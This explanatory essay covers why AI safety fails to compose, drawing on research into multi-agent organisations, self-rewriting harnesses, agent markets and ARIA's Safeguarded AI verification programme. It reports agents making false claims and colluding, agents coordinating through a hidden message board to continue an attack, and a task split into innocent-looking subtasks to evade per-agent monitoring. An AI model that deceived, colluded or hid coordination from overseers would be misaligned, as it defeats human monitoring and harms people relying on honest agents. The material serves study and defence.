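The people who can see a flaw are often not the ones who can fix it. Only the provider can change the server auction. It sees every bid, but it can't tell a false bid of 10 from a true one. B and C know that their bids are false, but they profit from saying nothing. On Pigou's roads, every driver can see the congestion, but no driver gains by switching to the wide road, so only an authority that can charge a toll or assign routes can keep the traffic divided. Leniency programmes address this problem by rewarding insiders for information and leaving a regulator to fix the flaw.

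The agents in Luo and colleagues' experiment correctly found that the log didn't fit within the message limit. They couldn't raise the limit or correct the feedback, so they changed how they interpreted the rule, which was the only thing they controlled. After training, one agent responded to the same feedback by planning to request the log in pieces, and it kept rejecting. That plan couldn't succeed within the 1,000-character limit either, so the log never arrived. The agents needed a way to tell the operator that the rule was unworkable, without also having the power to relax it.

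## When sound parts make an unsound whole

In the server auction, B and C could gain by lying together, though neither could gain by lying alone. Agents that share a goal and have no wish to cheat anyone can also do harm together that none of them could do alone.

A property is compositional if the whole must have it whenever every part does. Being lead-free is compositional, because a machine built entirely from lead-free parts contains no lead. Bleach and acidic toilet cleaner show that chemical safety is not compositional, since each is safe in its bottle but they give off chlorine gas when mixed. If the safety of AI systems is not compositional either, engineers who have checked every part still have to check how the parts combine.

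### The smallest case

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes an AI agent as a set of capabilities, such as reading a database or sending an email. Rules define which capabilities together make another one available. The closure of a set, written cl, is every capability an agent can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

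Suppose there are three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, of which f is forbidden, and one rule:

u1 and u2 together make f available

Suppose one agent holds only u1 and another holds only u2. The rule needs both, so it doesn't apply to either agent alone. Therefore cl({u1}) = {u1} and cl({u2}) = {u2}, and both agents are safe. If they pool what they have, the rule applies and cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}, so the pair is unsafe. This proves that safety isn't compositional in this model.

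In a hospital, u1 might be access to patients' records, u2 the ability to email outsiders, and f a leak of private data. An engineer testing either agent alone would find that it can't leak data, because the records agent can't send anything out and the email agent has nothing private to send.

The proof depends on a rule that requires two capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, we could trace f back, rule by rule, to a single capability that one agent held at the start. That agent could have reached f alone, so checking each agent separately would have caught it.

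The mathematics is elementary and much older than the paper, as Spera acknowledges. Logicians studied rules of this form in the 1970s, and security researchers have long known that attackers can combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. The paper's contribution is applying the idea to AI agents.

Spera's further claim that better components can't fix the problem is too strong for real systems. In the model, agents that work together pool everything, but real agents share only what the connection between them carries, so the hospital could stop the records agent from passing names to the email agent. The example is also consistent with the assume-guarantee rule. A contract for the records agent would have to include the assumption that nothing receiving its output can send messages outside, and that assumption fails as soon as somebody connects the email agent.

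A computer can quickly check one particular team if somebody has a complete list of the rules, because it can work out the closure in time proportional to the length of the list. Listing every dangerous combination in advance can be impossible. If f requires 20 things and there are two ways to get each, more than a million different minimal combinations lead to it. There is a fast way to decide whether one given combination is minimal, which is to compute its closure and then compute it again with each capability left out in turn. Spera, however, claims that this problem is coNP-complete, which would make a fast method very unlikely.

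Spera examined 900 recordings of AI agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, to see how common joint dependencies are. In 42.6% of the recordings, at least one step needed two or more earlier capabilities together. Engineers who map a system by drawing an arrow from one capability to the next would therefore often map it incorrectly.

The 42.6% figure does not measure how often such combinations are dangerous, because it includes harmless dependencies. In Spera's own example, a travel agent needs both a flight booking and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in the larger of the two datasets, and people checked a tenth of them. Spera has not finished repeating the study on other data. Spera has a provisional patent on the methods and works for a company that builds AI agents.

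### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a broader argument about properties that are harder to define than access to a database. He starts with understanding. A person can understand every part of a system and how the parts connect without understanding the whole. For example, someone can know how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, and how to write a program that trains a neural network, and still not know what is going on inside the trained network.

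Similarly, a system made entirely of mere tools may not be a mere tool itself. A transistor doesn't pursue goals or try to deceive anyone, but if an AI agent that does these things can be built, it can be built out of transistors.

Wentworth then asks whether a group of aligned agents must be aligned, and whether a group of corrigible agents (ones that accept correction from people) must be corrigible. He concedes that there is a decent argument for both when the agents are very capable. If they coordinate well and can predict how the whole group will behave, each can work out which of its own actions would keep the group aligned or corrigible, and will want to take them. The argument fails when each agent understands only a small part of what is happening, as people in large organisations usually do. In the extreme case, somebody could supervise every logic gate in a computer, see that none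 did anything suspicious, and learn nothing about whether the program was malicious.

This is a problem for proposals that divide work into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Wentworth argues that as the pieces get smaller, the result depends more on how they fit together, and judging each piece becomes less useful. He regards fitting the pieces together as the central problem, and as unsolved.

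One reply is that a fairly large network of aligned parts might be safe if the parts interact only in simple and predictable ways. Optimists about splitting questions among many copies of an AI seem to rely on ordinary language to connect the copies, and language loses a lot of information.

The transistor example shows that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. It doesn't show how often good parts produce a bad whole in practice, since nobody expected transistors to make a computer honest. There is a more direct result for corrigibility. According to Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have shown that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. Experiments are needed to determine how much this matters for today's models.

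### Organisations built from one model

In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with what they call AI organisations. These are groups of agents that run on the same model, have different roles and work towards a common goal. Several of the researchers are at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1.

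In ten of the 12 tasks, an AI consultancy answers a client's request for a business plan. The researchers based each request on conduct that a US federal agency had punished, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. Its managers, specialists and interns exchange emails, and one agent writes the final proposal. The single agent receives the same request and a list of the roles, and has to simulate a discussion among them before it writes its proposal.

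In the other two tasks, a project manager divides a piece of software among coding agents that approve each other's work. One program recommends news articles and should attract as many views as possible without spreading misinformation. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues designed the two tasks so that no program could fully meet both the business goal and the ethical one.

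In one example, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities who keep refinancing and paying late fees. In one run, the single agent refused to target them and suggested financial education and clearer fees instead. An organisation of agents proposed finding areas with household incomes below $45,000 and selling loans there on 18-month refinancing cycles. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, which the organisation dealt with in its final proposal by adding a plan for documents that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

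Seven language models from different companies graded the proposals. They graded ethics with a rubric based on Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The software scores came from running the programs and counting views, costs, misinformation and missed cases of sepsis. The table shows how far the average organisation differed from the average single agent, with every score converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

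| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

In the consultancy tasks, single Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than organisations did, on the graders' original scale of 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics. When Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals explain only about a fifth of the original gap.

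They also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. Raters were told to judge what would happen if a company carried out the plan, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average human rating was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organisations. The language models' ratings differed in the same direction but by somewhat more, averaging 0.85 for single agents and 0.42 for organisations.

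### Why the organisations did worse

Shen and colleagues read the agents' exchanges and propose two causes. One is that dividing a task narrows what each agent thinks about. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches just did their jobs. A single agent saw the whole problem and considered the ethics explicitly. Managers often left the ethical constraint out of the subtasks they wrote, so the work no longer took it into account.

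The other cause is poor coordination. Some agents ignored emails that raised concerns, and some of them then left the senders out of later emails. In the software teams, agents were too deferential. In one run, the agent writing the evaluation script came up with a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method, but approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict.

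Another news run shows how little ill will this requires. One agent wrote documentation that gave minimising misinformation as a goal. A different agent wrote the code that ranked the articles:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

When the system's confidence is 90%, an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 gets a priority of 0.90, and one with a score of 0.1 gets 0.34. The program therefore put the least reliable articles first. Misinformation made up 88% of its top 50, which attracted 4.1 million views. A single agent's program recommended 20% misinformation and attracted 2.7 million views. The formula would be a sensible way to choose articles for fact-checkers, so an agent that knew only its own subtask might have seen nothing wrong with it.

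This looks more like a mistake than a bad motive. It is the same failure as the unsound division of rooms between two robots.

### What failed to close the gap

The organisations' structure made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with hierarchical, flat or random connections. How many of the agents had prompts telling them to ignore ethics mattered more. The software teams already used peer approval, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without looking for conflicts with their own work.

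Using a newer model, Opus 4.5, almost closed the gap in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, and statistical analysis suggests that the upgrade improved the organisations specifically. In the news task, it raised the ethics scores of single agents and organisations by the same amount, about 0.21, so the gap remained. Somebody who tested only single agents in that task would have seen the improvement but not the gap. The researchers leave dedicated monitoring agents and organisation-wide constraints to future work, so nobody has yet shown that these would fail.

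They tried three other models. Sonnet 4 showed similarly large gaps, although its business scores were close when agents had ordinary prompts. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group. Organisations running GPT-5-Mini did worse at business because the agents often failed to format their emails correctly. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a shorter account of the work, Shen, Zhu and colleagues say that not all organisations are less ethical than single agents.

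The business grading also has weaknesses, because proposals lose marks for switching to a more ethical problem than the one the client posed and gain marks for having the most aggressive timetable. A single agent that declines to exploit poor borrowers therefore loses business marks almost automatically, so some of the organisations' gain of 0.55 reflects the same difference in ethics between them and single agents. The software results don't have this problem, and the gains there are much smaller.

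In the human check, one paid online worker rated each proposal, so the check doesn't show how much people agree. The workers' ratings correlated only moderately with the models' ratings (0.57, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Every task set profit against ethics, so the size of the gap doesn't generalize to ordinary office work. There is good evidence that alignment can fail to carry over from a model to a group of its copies, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens with current models, which are several generations newer than those tested.

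### Updates that are safe separately

Parts can also combine badly inside one agent. A language model acts through a harness, the software that holds its memory, instructions and tools. Some harnesses now rewrite themselves as the agent gains experience. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when developers check each update separately before accepting it.

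In their illustration, a rule gives members of an authorised group access to any bank account in the agent's memory. An update that adds Bob to the group is harmless while the memory contains no account, and an update that adds a company's account to the memory is harmless if Bob isn't in the group. After both updates, Bob can use the company's account. This is the same problem as in the u1 and u2 example, except that here it develops over time.

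Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of updates to different components, such as one to memory and one to a tool. None of the updates was designed as an attack. For each pair, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They kept a pair only if the first three versions were safe and the agent could still do its task with either update alone. Then they looked for violations in the version with both updates and examined the tool calls to confirm that the combination caused them.

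They found 43 failures across three benchmarks. The failure rate was 14% on one benchmark (22 of 157 pairs) and 1.5% on another (19 of 1,243). The third produced 2 failures but had only 11 usable pairs. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though each update and each pair was safe, so testing all the pairs would have missed them.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With three kinds of component and n stored items of each kind, the number of combinations that draw on at least two kinds is

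3n² + n³

The number of combinations is 1,300 when n is 10 and about 1.03 million when n is 100. Each new item also has to be tested with the old ones, which adds (1 + n)² − 1 combinations, or 10,200 when n is 100. An agent that learns something from every task would need thousands of tests after each one.

Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of which items seem likely to interact, and check a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. This left 3 of the 43 failures and required checks on only 20% to 34% of actions, while checking every action left 1 failure. A language model helps decide which interactions go on the map, so the map can still omit one. All the tests used one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B. A more capable agent might notice more of the dangerous combinations itself or find new ways to trigger them.

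### When neighbours change how an agent behaves

In Spera's proof, each agent's capabilities stay fixed until the two agents meet. A language model's behavior is less stable because it depends on what other agents write to it. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, using a simulated market where AI agents ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. The agents bought stock, set prices and emailed each other. The researchers instructed them to run their businesses profitably and neither encouraged nor discouraged deception.

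The researchers classified 2,583 emails from 13 models. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an offer to collude. They checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, with at least one in each of the 20 simulations. Repeating the classification with judges from two other model families gave 11.5% and 10.4%.

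About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and about 21% involved collusion. The false claims weren't necessarily lies. Of the 218 flagged emails with a record of the sender's reasoning, only 33 showed clear intent, although the records were summaries and could have left intent out. Carelessness seems to explain many of the false claims. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had looked at the records within the past simulated day.

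An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. If the chance would otherwise be 10%, these odds correspond to about 15.5%. Low stock was associated with 1.58 times the odds. Both are correlations, but the first held up when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself. An agent's good behavior in isolation is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave among dishonest agents.

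The whole 12.6% can't be counted as evidence that sound parts make an unsound whole, because any of these rival agents might have been just as careless with the truth when dealing with people. Li and colleagues compared agents in the market with agents running a business alone, but only on profit, so nobody knows how honest the same models are by themselves. When Claude lied and formed cartels in the same market, much of the fault lay in the individual agents. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this behavior to particular kinds of training, and that it disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8.

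The attack on Hugging Face raises a similar doubt. OpenAI's agents had set up a hidden message board, and Anderson describes one of them reasoning that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so. Agents also used exploits that others had posted, which may have let them succeed where they would have failed alone. But an agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The group seems to have worsened the behavior of agents that were already unsound.

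### Reliable results from unreliable parts

A group might also be better than its members. In February 2026, William Waites argued that AI developers should copy human institutions, which get dependable work from fallible people by restricting what each person can see and having some check others. He built such a system for writing documents. One agent drafts the text, a second checks its claims against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. When a task could be completed only by making things up, repeated criticism tended to move the system from fabrication towards an honest refusal.

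The principle is sound, and the car with three distance sensors could tolerate a bad camera in the same way. But Waites observed only one system, without a controlled comparison. A single agent that redrafted its text as many times might have improved as much, so his results don't show that the divided access was responsible. Checking a claim against a source is also easier than judging whether a lending plan is predatory.

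How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, and 20% when they miss the same ones. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors, and Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, reviewers approved work that put misinformation first. This doesn't refute Waites, because the reviewers were coders with their own subtasks, and none had the sole job of finding fault with the finished program. A fair test would add such a critic to the same teams, show it the original brief and let it reject the product.

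Dividing access would have kept the hospital's records away from its email agent, but an agent that sees only a fragment of the work can't detect that the whole is harmful. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had exploited this by using Claude to split an espionage campaign into innocent-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. An institution like the one Waites proposes therefore needs at least one member that sees everything, and its reliability then depends heavily on that member.

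### What each kind of check can detect

A proof about one part covers even rare situations, and engineers can locate a fault by seeing which check failed. But an engineer who examined the hospital's two agents separately would have approved both, and someone monitoring each of the hackers' agents separately would have seen mostly routine technical work. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues that found this weakness in monitors that follow one agent at a time.

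Testing the whole system can reveal a bad combination that nobody thought of. Running the news program and counting the false articles exposed the problem at once, without anyone having to understand how the agents had misread each other. But a test reveals only the interactions that occur during it. Zhang and colleagues tried an existing method that re-evaluates the entire harness after each update, and it still missed 12 of their 43 failures. If a dangerous combination occurs once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 test runs have less than a 10% chance of triggering it.

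A test of the whole, like a check of each part, measures only what the testers chose to measure. If they had counted only views, the program with 88% misinformation would have looked like the better one.

A proof about one part of a system still holds when other parts change, as long as its assumptions remain true, whereas a test result applies only to the version that engineers tested. An agent that updates its own memory may become a different version within hours. Checks at the moment of action, like those of Zhang and colleagues, avoid some of this problem because they examine the combination actually in use, but they have to detect the danger in time.

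Developers publish little evidence about groups of AI agents of any kind. According to Anderson, as of August 2026 the vending-machine market was the only multi-agent test in the reports that accompany new models, apart from some basic ones for Claude Opus 5.

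## Placing a global specification over verified parts

Engineers can also try to prove a property of the whole system directly. For the hospital's two agents, this property might be that patients' records never reach anyone outside the hospital without permission. The proof would need a precise statement of this rule and a description of everything the agents' actions could bring about, and it would have to show that none of those outcomes breaks the rule. Some AI safety researchers have proposed designs of this kind, with a global specification at the top and proofs about the components underneath.

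### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of designs. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that it never breaks a rule or an upper limit on the probability that it will. Three components produce the guarantee. The last column of the table applies them to an AI controller that decides which power stations supply an electricity grid.

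| Component | What it takes in | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The state of the world and an action by the AI | What could happen next | How lines and generators respond to each command |
| Safety specification | The possible courses of events in the model | Which ones are acceptable, and how likely the others may be | The chance of a blackout this year must stay below 1 in 10,000 |
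| Verifier | The AI system, the model and the specification | A proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation | A certificate that the controller stays within the limit |

Without a world model, engineers can prove facts only about the controller's inputs and outputs, for instance that it never sends a malformed command. But a well-formed command can still black out a city, depending on the grid.

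People don't have to understand how the AI makes its decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an understandable model of a domain may be easier to build than an understandable AI expert in it, as in chess, where the rules are much simpler than any policy for playing well. They add that people can learn only from experience which is easier in a given field.

They rank the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. World models range from a learned simulator that nobody can interpret, through causal models that experts have fully audited, to models proven to follow from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests to a sound bound on the probability of failure. One system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it. To keep the proof manageable, engineers can split the global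 claim into claims about parts of the system.

A safety specification also differs from a reward that a system maximises, because the system must be able to satisfy it completely. Once the controller has met the blackout limit, the specification gives it no reason to seek extreme ways of lowering the risk further. But "harm" may still need a proxy, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may have to be highly accurate to withstand a strong optimiser.

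### From the Open Agency Architecture to the gatekeeper

David Dalrymple had outlined much of this in an earlier draft, the Open Agency Architecture. It built on a model by Eric Drexler that separates specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution. Dalrymple intended it for a powerful AI that would build planetary-scale infrastructure to hold off catastrophe from other AI systems.

The draft depended on several hypotheses. One was that researchers could train a sufficiently accurate world model that people would understand as well as they understand existing science. Another, about the specification, was that people could identify a set of understandable features of the future, and that keeping those features within limits would make humanity's survival very likely. Dalrymple expected that if any of the hypotheses was false, researchers would find out before deploying anything.

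Critics objected that finding a suitable policy for such a task amounts to building and aligning a very powerful AI, which is the original problem. They also pointed out that a system able to find the policy would tend to exploit any weakness in the theorem. Another participant thought the plan far too ambitious and suggested starting with simulated worlds much simpler than ours. Dalrymple agreed with that as a first step.

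He went on to direct a programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, describes a "gatekeeper" that decides whether an AI system may operate:

1. AI models of roughly human ability help experts write the world model and the specification. People review every change, much as programmers review changes to code.
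2. Developers train a system for the task, possibly one far more capable than people, in a way that makes it easier to verify.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the system meets the specification under every starting condition the model allows.
4. A small program, which engineers have itself proved correct, checks the proof. Only a system that passes goes into use.

A gatekeeper can also work while the system is running. Before each action, a verifier checks that a simple backup controller would very likely still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If this check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over immediately. It can do so because the check before the previous action already covered the current situation.

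### The programme changes course

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme had three strands. The first would build languages and tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. The second, with £18 million, would train AI to use them. The third would demonstrate the result in a field such as electricity supply or clinical trials. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025).

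Dalrymple also hoped to change the incentives of rival AI developers. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he found that each could have reason to run powerful AI only inside such safeguards. This result requires AI-based defences to make the restriction unnecessary in less than 15 years, and the safeguarded systems to deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI until then.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the competition for the £18 million shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected, so he thought many of the skills he had planned to pay for would soon become available anyway. He would probably have selected none of the applicants.

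Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, later replaced him as director, and he became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million into verification tools. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

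ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason. The original plan relied on the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now regards as false. A gatekeeper protects people much less if anyone can obtain a similar model without one. ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish.

Cybersecurity suited the new plan for several reasons. AI is making attacks cheaper, and Dalrymple noted that feedback comes faster in information technology than in physical industries. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose communications have moved from dedicated wires to the internet. HACMS had shown that verified software could resist professional attackers, and AI might make the proofs cheap enough for much wider use.

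### The projects funded since

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for work in eight-week cycles. Each team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. A separate team, which can watch the work throughout, then attacks it for a week. In the last week, the builders study the results and choose their next target.

By late November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The earliest start date was 1 September, so no team had had time for more than one full cycle.

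Other parts of the programme have mostly produced groundwork. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. Galois, a software company, is developing a benchmark called Metron to find out where AI fails at formal reasoning about code. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams aim to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proofs. By September 2026, several of the theory projects had closed and others were continuing.

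In the short term, this is a move from global guarantees towards verified components. The 2024 plan was to prove limits on what an AI system would do to the world, whereas the cybersecurity teams prove properties of software that AI helps to write. For example, a proof that a firewall admits only authorised traffic shows that the firewall meets a local specification, but not whether an AI behind it would run the power grid safely.

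Ammann still wants the tools to express limits on harm from physical systems with neural controllers, and she lists energy, transport and medical devices among the later applications. But the programme no longer expects to persuade the world that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

ARIA attributed its change of course to the speed of AI progress, open availability and politics. It didn't report that anyone had built a gatekeeper for a physical system and found the world model too inaccurate. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether the original design would work.

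### Whether a world model can be accurate enough

Critics such as Andrew Dickson, writing in 2024, argue that nobody can model the physical world and human harm accurately enough for these proofs to provide much assurance. A valid proof that a controller can't cause a blackout is of little use if the model omits ice storms that bring down power lines. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic. The answer also depends on facts about human cells, which somebody has to measure.

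Defenders of the approach recommend starting with bounded domains. In 2024 Dalrymple looked for domains that scientists already understood and could measure, and where small differences in starting conditions wouldn't greatly change the result. An electricity grid fits these criteria much better than a national economy.

Software is especially well suited to specification and verification because an attacker who can only send data to a program has to exploit something the program does, and engineers can in principle specify everything it may do. ARIA excludes attacks that rely on deceiving employees, misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers or physical side channels from this argument. It cites estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, so even perfectly verified software would not prevent most of the total cost.

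Outside software, designers can include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example. If a property holds in the model for n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the property holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the grid controller acts every five minutes and ε is 1 in 10,000. The guarantee is 99% for 100 steps, or about eight hours, but only 37% for 10,000 steps, or about five weeks. If any error in the model might lead to a blackout, keeping the risk below 1 in 10,000 for those eight hours would require an ε of about one in a million. Somebody also has to estimate ε, which is hardest for events that nobody thought to include in the model.

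Designers can model people without predicting them by listing everything a person might do and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe in every case. Suppose a car needs three seconds to stop and the model allows pedestrians to move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. The car must be ready for anyone within 6 metres of its path. If the model allows a sprint of 7 metres per second, the distance grows to 21 metres, and the car could hardly drive through a city. A more cautious model gives a guarantee that covers more of what people might do, but there may be no useful system that can meet it.

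Runtime monitoring helps when the model is wrong. If the grid stops behaving as the model predicts, the backup controller can take over. This works if the monitor detects the mismatch in time and there is a safe state to return to. A self-driving car can usually pull over, but nobody can recall medical advice that a patient has already followed. Engineers can also limit the guarantee to a short period and verify the system again before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but the risk still accumulates unless they use each period to compare the model with what happened.

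Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow. A dangerous AI needs only one working plan and can correct its mistakes along the way, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do, using a model that people can audit.

Their remaining reply, which is stronger, is that every way of making AI safe, including testing, relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. But this doesn't show that a proof is worth its extra cost. When most of the doubt is about the world model, a team might learn more by spending its money on better measurements than on a proof.

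### What the top-level specification should contain

The founding thesis gives a sample specification in which the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. "Done nothing" has to be defined carefully, because if the controller has replaced the grid's human operators, doing nothing might mean letting the grid collapse and harming everyone who depends on it. Those people would then count as harmed whether or not the AI acted, so even a reckless controller would pass.

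Adam Chlipala, who argued for proofs that cover a whole stack, warned more generally in 2026 that complex specifications are the biggest risk in formal verification, and that human values would make an extremely complex one. He compares people to a legacy system, old software that engineers must work with even though nobody designed it to be easy to analyse. Evolution likewise did not select our values for being understandable to a computer.

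A complex specification also complicates the code and the proof. Each concern in the specification needs code to handle it, and the proof may have to cover the interaction between every pair of concerns. Ten concerns form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

Chlipala would therefore like a top-level specification that doesn't mention people. An AI could still build detailed models of people, and engineers would prove that these models serve some simpler ultimate goal. The models would be intermediate results, like the definition of C in his earlier example, and auditors would not have to read them. He also asks on philosophical grounds why a powerful AI's goals should come from humans, given that science has repeatedly made humans seem less central to the universe.

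But such a proof exposes only mistakes that affect its final theorem. If the ultimate goal doesn't mention people, an error in the AI's model of people could hurt them without affecting the goal, and the proof would still succeed. People left out of the specification could also go unprotected, like the cleaning that the clinic's managers forgot.

Somebody would also have to judge that the simpler goal was good for people, because the proof would not show this. That judgment would need an informal argument, which would bring back the complexity and which no program would check. Chlipala allows that people may not be clever enough to write a specification that avoids modelling humans, and argues only that the attempt is worthwhile.

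In his draft, Dalrymple took a middle position. He looked for a conservative property that would rule out some of the worst outcomes and secure a basic minimum, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. He didn't try to formalise everything people value. He pointed to laws as a precedent, since societies have reduced harm by defining more and more formally which things are definitely bad.

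One objection is that people are poor at judging formal statements, even ones a few hundred lines long, so it might be better to ask them directly whether a plan is good. Dalrymple replied that informal judgements are also inconsistent, because people disagree with each other and the same person may judge equivalent cases differently. A narrow specification seems more practical for now, provided nobody mistakes it for a complete account of safety. For example, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make listed pathogens would be valuable even though its specification covers very little of what people care about.

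### What people still have to review

If AI writes the proofs, people can leave the checking to a small proof checker. Dalrymple points out that the checker's feedback is much harder for an AI to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers would fail the proof check.

The remaining loopholes are in the specification and the model. Suppose the model assumes that two power lines fail independently, although they hang from the same pylons. A controller that relies on one line whenever the other fails will be easy to prove safe, so an AI searching for provably safe controllers may well choose it. A stronger search is more likely to find controllers whose proofs depend on mistakes like this.

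Ammann accordingly expects the trusted base to become concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. For the grid, they would have to ask:

- whether the specification covers every kind of failure that matters, including those that fall short of a blackout
- whether the model's assumptions about equipment, weather and attackers are true
- whether the proof applies to the version of the controller that is actually running

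ARIA hired attackers for its cybersecurity projects because a proof can leave all of these open. An attack that succeeds against verified software shows reviewers which assumption to examine. A week of failed attacks is weaker evidence, because the attackers may have missed the same thing as the builders.

AI can help with the review by suggesting specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two drafts disagree. For example, it might show the grid's operators a storm in which one draft lets the controller cut off a hospital and the other doesn't. The operators can judge that case more easily than two pages of logic. Ammann's programme is developing tools of this sort to bring edge cases and hidden assumptions to people's attention.

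But the proof doesn't check the specification, so a misleading draft from an AI could pass every later stage. This may be why the original gatekeeper design limited the drafting models to roughly human ability. Ammann lists as open questions how much help people can safely get from AI and whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

The proof can show that the risk of a blackout is below 1 in 10,000, but the people who depend on the grid may want a lower limit or disagree about who should lose power first. Because these decisions are not technical, Ammann wants those affected to help set the specification, even when they are unsure how much risk they would accept.
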